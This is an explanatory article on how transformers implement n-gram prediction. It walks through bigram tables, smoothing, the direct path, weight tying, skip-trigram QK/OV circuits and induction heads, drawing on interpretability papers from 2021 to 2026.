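# How transformers implement n-gram prediction: the evidence from bigram and induction circuits

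## N-gram models, transformers and what would count as evidence

An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words just before it, using counts of which words have followed which. Andrey Markov used the method in 1913 to predict whether the next letter of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* would be a vowel or a consonant, and Claude Shannon applied it to English words in 1948. By the mid-1970s, two research groups had built speech recognition systems on it (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

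Transformers, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have the same basic task as n-gram models, which is to output a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts a transformer's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions improve. Nobody programs word counts into it, so researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure the weights carry out. A natural guess is that this procedure includes n-gram prediction. Researchers can test the guess through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations as well as its outputs.

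### Predicting by counting

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the fixed list of V possible tokens. Given the text so far, the model produces a next-token distribution, which assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These V probabilities add up to 1.

Ideally those probabilities would depend on the whole text so far. Counting cannot deliver that, because most long stretches of text have never occurred before. An n-gram model therefore assumes that only the last n−1 tokens matter. A unigram model (n = 1) ignores context and uses each token's overall frequency. A bigram model uses one previous token and a trigram model two. The simplest estimate for a bigram model is a ratio of counts:

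P(b | a) = C(a b) / C(a)

C(a b) is the number of times b comes directly after a, and C(a) is the number of times a occurs with any token after it. For longer contexts, a string of n−1 tokens replaces a.

Suppose the entire training text is this, with each word and each full stop as one token:

> the cat sat . the dog sat . the cat saw the dog . the cat ran .

"The" occurs five times, three times before "cat" and twice before "dog", so its row in the bigram table has 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The other rows are calculated the same way.

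| Current token | the | cat | dog | sat | saw | ran | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| sat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| saw | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ran | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| . | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "saw the", the bigram model gives "cat" the highest probability because it uses only the word "the". A trigram model uses both words and gives "dog" a probability of 1, but that estimate is based on a single occurrence of "saw the".

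That trade-off gets worse very quickly as n grows. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 tokens, of which 29,066 are distinct, so there are about 844 million possible bigrams and 7 × 10^17 possible 4-grams. Nearly all of them have a count of zero. Jurafsky and Martin list only six continuations of "It cannot be" in all of Shakespeare, and a 4-gram model continuing from there produces "It cannot be but so", which is a line from *King John*. With enough data, the extra context does improve prediction. They trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing among. Perplexity fell from 962 for unigrams to 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams.

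A zero in the table does real damage, because one unseen pair makes the probability of a whole text zero. Smoothing is the general name for repairs. Add-α smoothing pretends that every continuation occurred α extra times:

P(b | a) = (C(a b) + α) / (C(a) + αV)

With α = 1 and the seven-token vocabulary above, "ran" after "dog" rises from 0 to 1/9, while "sat" after "dog" drops from 1/2 to 2/9. That is a heavy tax on what the text actually contained, and with realistic vocabularies an α of 1 takes far too much. Interpolation, in the version named after Jelinek and Mercer, mixes models of different lengths:

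P(c | a b) = λ₃ P₃(c | a b) + λ₂ P₂(c | b) + λ₁ P₁(c), where the λs add up to 1

Here P₃, P₂ and P₁ are the trigram, bigram and unigram estimates. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, "cat" after "saw the" gets a probability of 0.21 instead of 0, and "dog" gets 0.64 instead of 1. Back-off uses the longest context that has a count, so after the unseen pair "ran the" it drops the oldest token, "ran", and uses the row for "the".

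None of the three methods lets an n-gram model use its counts for "cat" to improve its predictions about "dog", however similar the two words are. A neural network can apply what it learns about one word to the other by giving them similar internal representations. This difference matters when interpreting a match between a network's predictions and a table of counts.

### Counts from the training data and counts from the page

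The counts can come from two places. Corpus n-gram statistics describe how often tokens follow one another in the training data. In-context n-gram statistics describe how often they do so in the text that the model is processing now. Take the sentence "Harry Baker repairs boats in Hull, and on Sundays Harry". If "Potter" is the commonest token after "Harry" in the training data, a corpus bigram model predicts "Potter". An in-context bigram model predicts "Baker", the only token that has followed "Harry" so far. (A good writer would probably go on with a verb, which neither count suggests.)

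A transformer needs different mechanisms to use corpus statistics and in-context statistics. It has no access to its training data when it runs, so it can use corpus statistics only if its weights store them in some form. It can compute in-context statistics from the input by finding earlier occurrences of the current context and counting which tokens came next. Induction heads, a kind of component that researchers first described in 2021, do something close to this.

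Sparsity is a bigger problem in context, because a page contains far less text to count than a corpus. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues point out that long contexts rarely repeat exactly within a prompt, too rarely for reliable prediction, and that pure counting gives every unseen continuation a probability of zero. A transformer that predicts well from in-context counts presumably needs some form of smoothing too.

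### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking up a column in its embedding matrix W_E. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each position of the text. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, whose *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out much of the vocabulary for this work, treat the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

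h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head averages the values using these weights, which add up to 1, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Different matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies from there.

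The feed-forward layer, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

After the last layer the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector into V scores, the logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

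p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, apart from rescaling, of contributions from the embedding, the heads and the feed-forward layers. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single head contributes to a single prediction.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. A path through the network that bypasses attention can use only the current token and perhaps its position, so it can supply bigram statistics at most. Trigram statistics, and anything else that depends on earlier tokens, require attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers and goes straight from embedding to unembedding. The best its weights can do is approximate bigram log-probabilities.

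Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprisal over the training text. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the small text above, the bigram model's surprisal for "cat" after "the" is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and for "dog" it is 0.92. Among all predictors that use only the current token, the table of bigram frequencies has the lowest loss on the training text. Ordinary next-token training therefore pushes a network towards n-gram statistics wherever it has nothing better to use. This is a good reason to look for n-gram prediction inside transformers, though it does not show where to look or whether the search will succeed.

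### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Transformers do bigram prediction" could mean any of the following:

1. Some setting of the weights would make a transformer behave as a bigram model.
2. A trained transformer's predictions resemble those of a bigram model.
3. A particular part of a trained transformer computes bigram predictions.
4. The trained transformer's own predictions depend on that part.

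Each needs its own test, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

A claim about what transformers could represent needs a mathematical proof, usually by construction. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that transformers with hard or sparse attention can represent any n-gram model exactly. Hard attention puts all its weight on the best-matching position or positions, and sparse attention can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which cannot produce weights of exactly zero, as *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) acknowledges, so the proof does not strictly cover them. This limitation is fairly small because, for texts of limited length, softmax can approximate hard attention arbitrarily closely when the differences in score are large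 enough. The larger limitation is that proving suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them.

Behavioural tests measure how closely a transformer resembles an n-gram model, treating the transformer as a black box. They run both models on the same unseen text and compare their distributions, for instance by correlating their surprisals token by token. A high correlation shows that the outputs are similar, but it is little evidence of how the transformer produces them. A network that had learned that nouns follow "the", and which nouns are common, would match much of a bigram table without storing the table. A low correlation does not rule out bigram computation either, because part of the network may compute bigram predictions that later layers correct with better information.

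Showing that a particular part of a model computes n-gram predictions requires examining that part. In very small models, researchers can multiply out the weight matrices to see which tokens raise the scores of which others. In larger ones, they trace what a head attends to and what it writes, or run the part in isolation. D'Angelo and colleagues first showed that a transformer could compute n-gram predictions by setting the weights of a two-layer circuit by hand so that it produced smoothed in-context n-gram estimates. They then trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that their predictions agreed with those of the hand-built circuit. Agreement alone would not show that the trained models worked the same way, so they also checked the attention patterns. Early heads copied the tokens one and two positions back and a later head matched contexts, as in the hand-built circuit.

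If a small decoder trained on a network's internal vectors can extract a prediction, the information needed for that prediction is available at that point, but the network does not necessarily compute the prediction there. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) fitted a single linear map from token embeddings to approximate bigram predictions, using none of the transformer's layers. In two of the three models they tried, the resulting surprisals correlated with true bigram surprisals at above 0.9. The embeddings identify the current token, and the fitted map learned to turn that information into a prediction of the next one.

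The standard causal test of whether a part matters to the full model is ablation, which means removing the part, or overwriting its output with zeros, an average or values from another text, and measuring how much the model's performance drops. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it from the full model destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour alone or, in Chang and Bergen's more general version, when added to some minimal network that researchers already understand. For example, a head that fetches the previous token may be necessary for trigram prediction but not sufficient, because something else must turn the pair of tokens into a prediction. If two separate circuits make the same prediction, each may be sufficient without being necessary.

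The whole model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so the interesting claims are about small parts of it, and they must specify a behaviour. If ablating a component ruins the model's text, the component may have supplied bigram predictions, or it may only have kept the residual stream in a form that later layers can use. The damage looks much the same in both cases. Removing a random set of weights of the same size is a useful control, but it only rules out the possibility that any damage of that size would have had the same effect. If ablating the component has no effect, the component may still normally contribute to the behaviour, because a backup may have taken over.

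Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that even a clean ablation result establishes only the effect of one kind of intervention on the prompts tested, and does not show that the behaviour has a unique location. Sufficiency tests have a similar limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) stresses that a successful intervention need not recover the computation that the untouched model performs. Chang and Bergen likewise caution about their own work that a set of weights that makes bigram predictions when all the others are zero does not prove that the intact model makes hidden bigram predictions along the way.

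An n-gram circuit should not have to pass every test perfectly. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. They attribute much of the difficulty to redundant pathways and to components outside the circuit that handle its edge cases.

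## Bigrams and skip-trigrams read from the weights of very small models, 2021

In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues, a group at the AI company Anthropic, set out to reverse-engineer transformers by starting with the smallest ones that predict text at all. They had made little headway with feed-forward layers, so they trained models that had none, with two attention layers at most. A layer typically had 12 heads, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, which makes the residual stream 768 numbers wide. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. (GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with feed-forward layers.)

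### A model with no layers

A zero-layer model looks up the current token's vector in W_E and multiplies it by W_U:

logits = W_U W_E t

Here t is a list of V entries, all 0 except for a 1 marking the current token. The product W_U W_E is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. The score for token b after token a is the dot product u_b · e_a, where e_a is the input vector of a and u_b is the output vector of b.

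No earlier token enters this formula, which is why a bigram table is the best the model can do. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with these bigram probabilities, and their natural logarithms in brackets:

| Current token | Barack | Obama | spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 0.05 (−3.00) | 0.90 (−0.11) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
| Obama | 0.05 (−3.00) | 0.05 (−3.00) | 0.90 (−0.11) |
| spoke | 0.70 (−0.36) | 0.20 (−1.61) | 0.10 (−2.30) |

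When the current token is "Barack", a model that gives "Obama" a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest evenly has an average loss of 0.39. Lowering that probability to 0.80 increases the loss to 0.43, and raising it to 0.98 increases the loss to 0.48. The slope of the average loss with respect to a token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus the token's true frequency in this row. Training therefore raises the logit when the model's probability is too low, lowers it when the probability is too high, and stops changing it only when the probability equals the true frequency. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the logits that reproduce the row's frequencies are the logarithms in brackets, plus any constant added to the whole row.

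A bigram table for three tokens is easy to fit, but one for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, and W_E and W_U together contain only about 77 million numbers. The model has to represent the table in 768 dimensions, so it can only approximate the bigram log-likelihoods. Elhage and colleagues point out that many word embeddings from before transformers also amount to a compressed table of this kind.

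### The direct path in larger models

The product W_U W_E reappears in transformers of every size as the direct path, the part of the logits that comes straight from the current token's embedding.

In a larger model, the direct path no longer needs to hold the whole bigram table, because attention heads and feed-forward layers predict much of it. For example, a layer that has learned some grammar can make all nouns more likely after "the". Elhage and colleagues say that the direct path fills the remaining gaps, and that it often seems to help with pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The name "unembedding" for W_U is misleading, because if W_U simply undid W_E, the direct path would predict that every token repeats itself.

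The largest entries of W_U W_E do not always show what a model's direct path has learned. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest direct-path entry for the last input token, "IN", is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that entry changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

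Turner, Wu and Batson call such entries interference weights and attribute them to the same shortage of dimensions. The vectors for 4,096 tokens cannot all be independent of one another in 256 dimensions, so useful entries come with accidental ones. The accidental entry for "utions" does little damage because other paths lower that token's score again. When they ranked the entries for "IN" by their effect on the model's output probabilities, "utions" fell about three orders of magnitude below the top entries, and "E" rose to second place behind "T". A large entry in W_U W_E is therefore weak evidence of a learned bigram until someone checks it against data.

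### When input and output share one matrix

Some models save parameters by using the same vectors for input and output, which researchers call tying the embeddings. In the notation above, u_b = e_b for every token. The direct-path score for b after a is then e_b · e_a, which equals the score for a after b, e_a · e_b. The table is therefore symmetric, so raising the score of "Obama" after "Barack" raises the score of "Barack" after "Obama" by the same amount.

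Softmax allows a little asymmetry, because it divides each row by its own total. "Barack" can still be improbable after "Obama" if another token scores much higher there. But symmetric scores make the probability of going round a loop of three tokens the same in both directions, since both products multiply the same three exponentiated scores and divide by the same three row totals. In the three-token table, the probability of going from "Barack" to "Obama" to "spoke" and back to "Barack" is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70, or 0.567. In the opposite direction it is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.0005. Because these differ, no choice of tied vectors can reproduce the table.

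Another problem with tying is that if the direct path promotes "Barack Obama", it must also promote "Barack Barack" or "Obama Obama" at least as strongly. A dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so at least one of the two words must score at least as high with itself as with the other.

Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* illustrates the symmetry argument against tying with " The", which often follows a full stop but rarely precedes one. It calls tying "wildly unprincipled and annoying", but says it makes little difference to performance, presumably because a model with layers has other ways to predict bigrams. A feed-forward layer can break the symmetry by transforming the current token's vector before the model applies W_U, and Chang and Bergen later traced bigram prediction mainly to the first feed-forward layer.

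The argument applies to GPT-2, which ties its embeddings and has often been studied in interpretability research. It applies to fewer of the large models that came later. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, report that Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep separate matrices, and that Qwen3 models tie them at up to 4 billion parameters and separate them at 8 billion and above.

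They also tested whether a tied matrix ends up more like an input matrix or an output matrix. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B by finding the best linear map between matrices and measuring how similar the matched token vectors were. The tied matrix had a similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. It is closer to the output matrix because the output side contributes much larger updates early in training. Scaling up the input side's updates reduced this bias.

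This leaves the first layers with input vectors suited to a different purpose. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a correction to the vectors entering the first layer to bring their prediction, read through W_U, as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The remaining gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. The fitted correction could undo the symmetry, so symmetry alone cannot explain the difference between the models. However, the two models were trained on different versions of the dataset, which may account for some of the difference.

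### Adding one layer of attention

Elhage and colleagues next added one attention layer and expanded the whole model into a sum. Write t_j for the token at position j, W_V^h for the matrix that produces head h's value vectors, and W_O^h for the matrix that multiplies their weighted average. Every step from tokens to logits is linear except the choice of attention weights, so the logits at position i are:

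logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_{j≤i} A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

The first term is the direct path. Each head adds one more term, in which A^h_ij is the share of head h's attention on position j when the model predicts from position i.

The matrix in brackets is the head's OV circuit. It has a column for each token the head might attend to and a row for each token it might promote. Each entry is the amount by which full attention to the column's token raises the logit of the row's token.

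A similar table determines the attention. The query at position i is W_Q W_E t_i and the key at position j is W_K W_E t_j, and their dot product is the attention score:

score_ij = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_j

The matrix in brackets here is the QK circuit. It lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. (Position also affects the scores, since these models add position information to queries and keys. The formula leaves it out.)

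A skip-trigram corresponds to one entry in each table. For "keep … in mind", the QK entry for "in" and "keep" measures how strongly "in" attends back to "keep", and the OV entry for "keep" and "mind" measures how much that attention raises "mind". If both are large, the model raises the probability of "mind" whenever the current token is "in" and "keep" occurred somewhere earlier. Nanda's glossary notes that this is a poorer rule than the trigram "keep in mind", because it wrongly raises "mind" after text like "Keep the receipt from the shop we met in". However, a single head can implement it easily.

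Elhage and colleagues argue that it is legitimate to separate where a head attends from what it writes, because one could run the model twice. The first run records every head's attention weights. The second uses those weights instead of computing new ones, so its logits are a linear function of the tokens.

### Most heads copy

Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and found some that reflect knowledge of the world. One head made "nes" more likely after "K" if "Israel" had occurred earlier, as Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Other heads had learned the conventions of LaTeX or HTML.

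Mostly, though, the heads copied. Attending to a token raised that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK circuits limited the copying by attending only to earlier tokens that might reasonably follow the current one. This combines the two kinds of statistics, since the candidates come from the context and are filtered by something like a bigram table, learned from the training corpus and stored in the QK circuit.

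Another case came from the way tokenizers split words. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is two, "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph", in effect continuing an earlier occurrence of the word. Two-layer models learned to do this for almost any token, using induction heads.

A few heads attended mainly by position, including one that attended to either the current token or the one before it. Such a head brings the model closer to trigram prediction but does not fully implement it. The head adds a score that depends on the previous token, and the direct path adds a score that depends on the current token, but no term depends on the particular pair.

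Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count the copying heads without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector of an OV matrix M is a weighted mixture of tokens, v, for which Mv = λv. Attending to that mixture raises or lowers the logits of the same mixture in proportion to the eigenvalue λ. A positive λ indicates a set of tokens that raise one another's logits, such as plural words, or one word in several capitalisations. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Most of the trained heads had strongly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model did a significant amount of copying, which matched the impression from reading the tables by hand.

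They acknowledged that the measure has weaknesses. All the eigenvalues of a matrix can be positive even though some token lowers its own logit. Suppose attending to X adds 5 to the logit of X and −2 to that of Y, and attending to Y adds 4 to the logit of X and −1 to that of Y. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, even though attending to Y lowers Y's logit. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here 5 − 1 = 4, so positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average.

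It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carried over gender, number or tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings, but did not copy individual tokens. They also considered alternatives to the eigenvalues, such as looking at the diagonal directly or counting how often a token promotes itself more than any other. These gave similar results, and the group kept the eigenvalues as strong evidence but not proof. Because all three imperfect measures agree with manual inspection, the finding that most heads copy looks safe, though the exact figure of 10 depends on what counts as copying.

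### Keep in bay, keep at mind

Storing skip-trigrams in two separate tables limits what a head can represent. The current token affects how much attention an earlier token gets, but not what the head writes once it attends there.

Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It gives "keep" 0.5 of its attention when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at". Its OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay" for full attention to "keep". The actual boosts are the products:

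| Current token | Boost to "mind" | Boost to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| at | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The head promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" as well as the correct phrases, "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". After "at", it raises "mind" more than "bay". A logit boost of 1.6 multiplies the odds of "mind", relative to a token the head does not affect, by about 5. Changing the attention cannot correct this ordering, because the boosts to "mind" and "bay" stay in the ratio 4 to 3 whatever the current token is.

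The direct path can limit the harm by giving "mind" a low score after "at" in general, since "at mind" is rare in any text. Or the model can use two heads with different OV circuits, as Nanda suggests, so that one attends to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at". Elhage and colleagues often found faults of this kind and judged them probably a worthwhile tradeoff for a model with few heads. They did not estimate how much the faults increase the loss. Still, predictions like this make reading the weights worthwhile, because someone who saw only the model's outputs would struggle to explain why it favoured "keep at mind".

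### Tokens compete for attention

Elhage and colleagues described the one-layer model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. Other researchers later objected that this is not literally true. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the attention a token receives depends on every other token in the context.

In the example above, half of the attention from "in" went to "keep". If the context had one more token with the same attention score as "keep", the share for "keep" would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 and its boost to "mind" from 2.0 to 1.33, even though "keep", "in" and both tables would be unchanged.

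This allows a one-layer model to do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. For example, suppose a language has only four sentences: "hot day so yes", "hot night so no", "cold day so no" and "cold night so yes". At "so", a skip-trigram model adds one score for the first word, one for the second and a constant for "so" itself. It predicts "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. The totals for "hot day" and "cold night" must therefore be positive, and those for "hot night" and "cold day" must be negative. But the two pairs have the same sum, because each pair contains every word once and the constant twice. That sum can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of scores predicts the last word of all four sentences correctly.

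Two attention heads can solve the problem. If "cold" is present, one head puts nearly all its attention on that word and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second word and writes "yes" for "day" and "no" for "night". The other head writes nothing if "hot" is present, and otherwise writes "no" for "day" and "yes" for "night".

One of the framework's authors replied that the example was clarifying. They had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but hadn't realised that the competition could have this effect. They saw it as an interaction between skip-trigrams, not a reason to abandon them, and compared it to proteins that compete to bind to the same molecule, where biologists still find it useful to tabulate how strongly each one binds. The author added that when the paper described skip-trigram models as independent, the word referred to the heads, not to the skip-trigrams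 within a head. The paper had mentioned in a note that attention depends on all the available source tokens, but didn't develop the point.

The critics' deeper complaint was that nobody can tell what an entry does without knowing which other tokens usually appear in the context. A head might suggest related nouns in news articles but stop doing so in computer code, where it attends strongly to programming keywords instead. Its noun entries alone would not show this difference. The author replied that explanations tied to one kind of text worried them more, because safety depends on how a model behaves on text unlike its training data.

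The critics are right about the mathematics, and the reply concedes this. How far trained language models depart from the skip-trigram description is a separate, empirical question. The critics reported an informal attempt to measure the gap, in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described such a model "somewhat but not excellently". A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a later study of how computation is spread across attention heads, speculated that the skip-trigram picture had led other researchers to misread what their models were doing.

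### Understanding a table with billions of entries

Elhage and colleagues wrote that whether anyone now understood one-layer models depended on what "understood" meant. They compared their position to having the weights of a giant linear regression or knowing how to query a very large database. Every parameter had a stated meaning in terms of tokens, and no unknown algorithm remained, but the tables contained far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

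With 12 heads, there are 12 QK tables, 12 OV tables and one table for the direct path, each with about 2.5 billion entries, so a model of roughly 79 million parameters expands into more than 60 billion entries. These entries are not fully comparable, because adding a constant to all of a token's attention scores doesn't change the softmax output. An attention score of 3 from "in" and one of 3 from "at" can therefore produce very different amounts of attention. An entry near zero also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the corresponding skip-trigram, since another head may supply it.

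Elhage and colleagues hoped for a way to summarise the tables. Turner, Wu and Batson tried discarding the entries that do not matter. They replaced the feed-forward layer of their one-layer model with a stand-in whose units are easier to interpret, then expanded the model in a similar way, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38. But nearly half of a random sample of the weights improved the model's predictions slightly on average, which left tens of millions to interpret even in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that individual tokens are the wrong units for such a table, and that one built from broader categories, such as tokens that end words and tokens that begin them, might be far smaller.

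## Induction heads: matching an earlier token and copying what followed, 2021 to 2022

When Elhage and colleagues trained models with two attention layers, they found heads in the second layer that, unlike the copying heads in one-layer models, use what followed the current token earlier in the same text. If the text contains "A B" and A occurs again, these heads raise the score of B. Elhage and colleagues named them induction heads, after the inference that whatever followed A before will follow it again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads might explain most of what transformers of any size learn from their context.

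### Why one attention layer is not enough

In the earlier example, "Harry Baker repairs boats in Hull, and on Sundays Harry", a head that predicts "Baker" by copying must attend from the second "Harry" to "Baker", which is the right target because "Harry" comes just before it. In a one-layer model, however, the attention score between two positions depends only on the positions and the tokens at them, so the token before "Baker" cannot affect it. The head could attend to the first "Harry", but copying from there would only predict "Harry" again. It could also store that "Baker" often follows "Harry", but this would not help with a surname that never followed "Harry" in training.

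Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer's size must grow at least in proportion to n if it is to find the token after the latest earlier occurrence of the current token in every input of length n. They measured size as the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. A two-layer transformer can do the same task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

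In the proof, one person knows k bits, and another wants a particular one of them but cannot tell the first person which. The first person's message must therefore be at least k bits long. The k bits are placed in a sequence, each with a 0 before it, except the wanted bit, which has a question mark before it. The sequence ends with another question mark. The wanted bit is the token that followed the earlier question mark, so a transformer that solves the task outputs it. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, which can be calculated from a sum over the first person's tokens and a sum over the second person's. The first person could therefore send only their own sums, which take about hmp bits, and the second could finish the calculation. Since the message must be at least k bits long, hmp cannot be much smaller than k if the transformer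 solves the task.

The theorem describes how the required size grows with input length, but it does not rule out induction in an ordinary one-layer model at ordinary lengths. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits, the product of the three, hmp, is about 147,000, well above the 8,192 tokens that Olsson and colleagues' small models could read at once. The evidence that one-layer models do not learn induction comes from the ones that Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues trained, in which nobody found an induction head.

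### How two heads do it

With two layers, the work divides between two heads:

1. At "Baker", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position just before and copies "Harry" from there. The residual stream at "Baker" now contains the embedding of "Baker" and, in other directions, a record that "Harry" came before it.
2. At the second "Harry", the induction head in the second layer computes a query from the current token, "Harry".
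3. The induction head computes its keys from the records that the previous-token head left. The key at "Baker" therefore represents "Harry" and matches the query, so most of the attention goes to "Baker".
4. The induction head's OV circuit reads the embedding of "Baker" and raises the logit of "Baker".

If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and writes almost nothing.

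Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for when a later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. K-composition and Q-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it copies.

The algebra shows where the shift by one position comes from. A previous-token head p that attends perfectly adds W_O^p W_V^p W_E t_{j−1} to the residual stream at position j. When the induction head computes its key from that stream, its attention score gains a term that one-layer models lack:

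t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O^p W_V^p W_E) t_{j−1}

Here W_Q and W_K belong to the induction head. The term compares the current token with the token before position j and adds to the attention on position j. Elhage and colleagues write it as Id ⊗ A^{h₋₁} ⊗ W. Id means that no information moves on the query side, A^{h₋₁} is the attention pattern that moves information forward by one position on the key side, and W is the matrix in brackets. For induction, W must have large entries on its diagonal, so that each token matches itself.

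The example has 12 tokens, including the start token. If a match contributes 6 to the attention score and every other position scores 0, "Baker" receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 11), or 97 per cent of the attention. If full attention raises the logit of the attended token by 5, the logit of "Baker" goes up by about 4.9, which multiplies its odds by about 130.

The calculation would be the same for any other name. An induction head differs from a stored bigram table because its weights contain a rule for matching and copying, with no entry for the pair "Harry Baker". If "Harry" has occurred several times with different successors, the head splits its attention among them. Later experiments on Markov chains tested whether heads count such transitions accurately.

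### Checking the circuit in a two-layer model

To find out which heads worked together, Elhage and colleagues measured how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For K-composition the score is:

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_QK is W_Qᵀ W_K for the later head, and W_OV is W_O W_V for the earlier one. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to. After the value expected for random matrices was subtracted, only K-composition stood out, between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token. Most other heads seemed to act alone, as skip-trigram heads do.

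They later published a correction to that figure. To save time, their code reordered the matrices in the product, which preserves the eigenvalues but not necessarily the Frobenius norm. The mistaken score responded mainly to cases where the later head's queries used the directions that the earlier head wrote to. Induction heads should do this, so the figure showed their composition clearly but hid other kinds. In the corrected figure, the link to the previous-token head was just as important, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit is a simplification even of this small model.

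The behavioural test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so stored knowledge about which tokens usually follow which was useless. The heads still attended from each repeated token to the token that had followed its earlier copy. This is good evidence that they use in-context statistics, but it does not show how.

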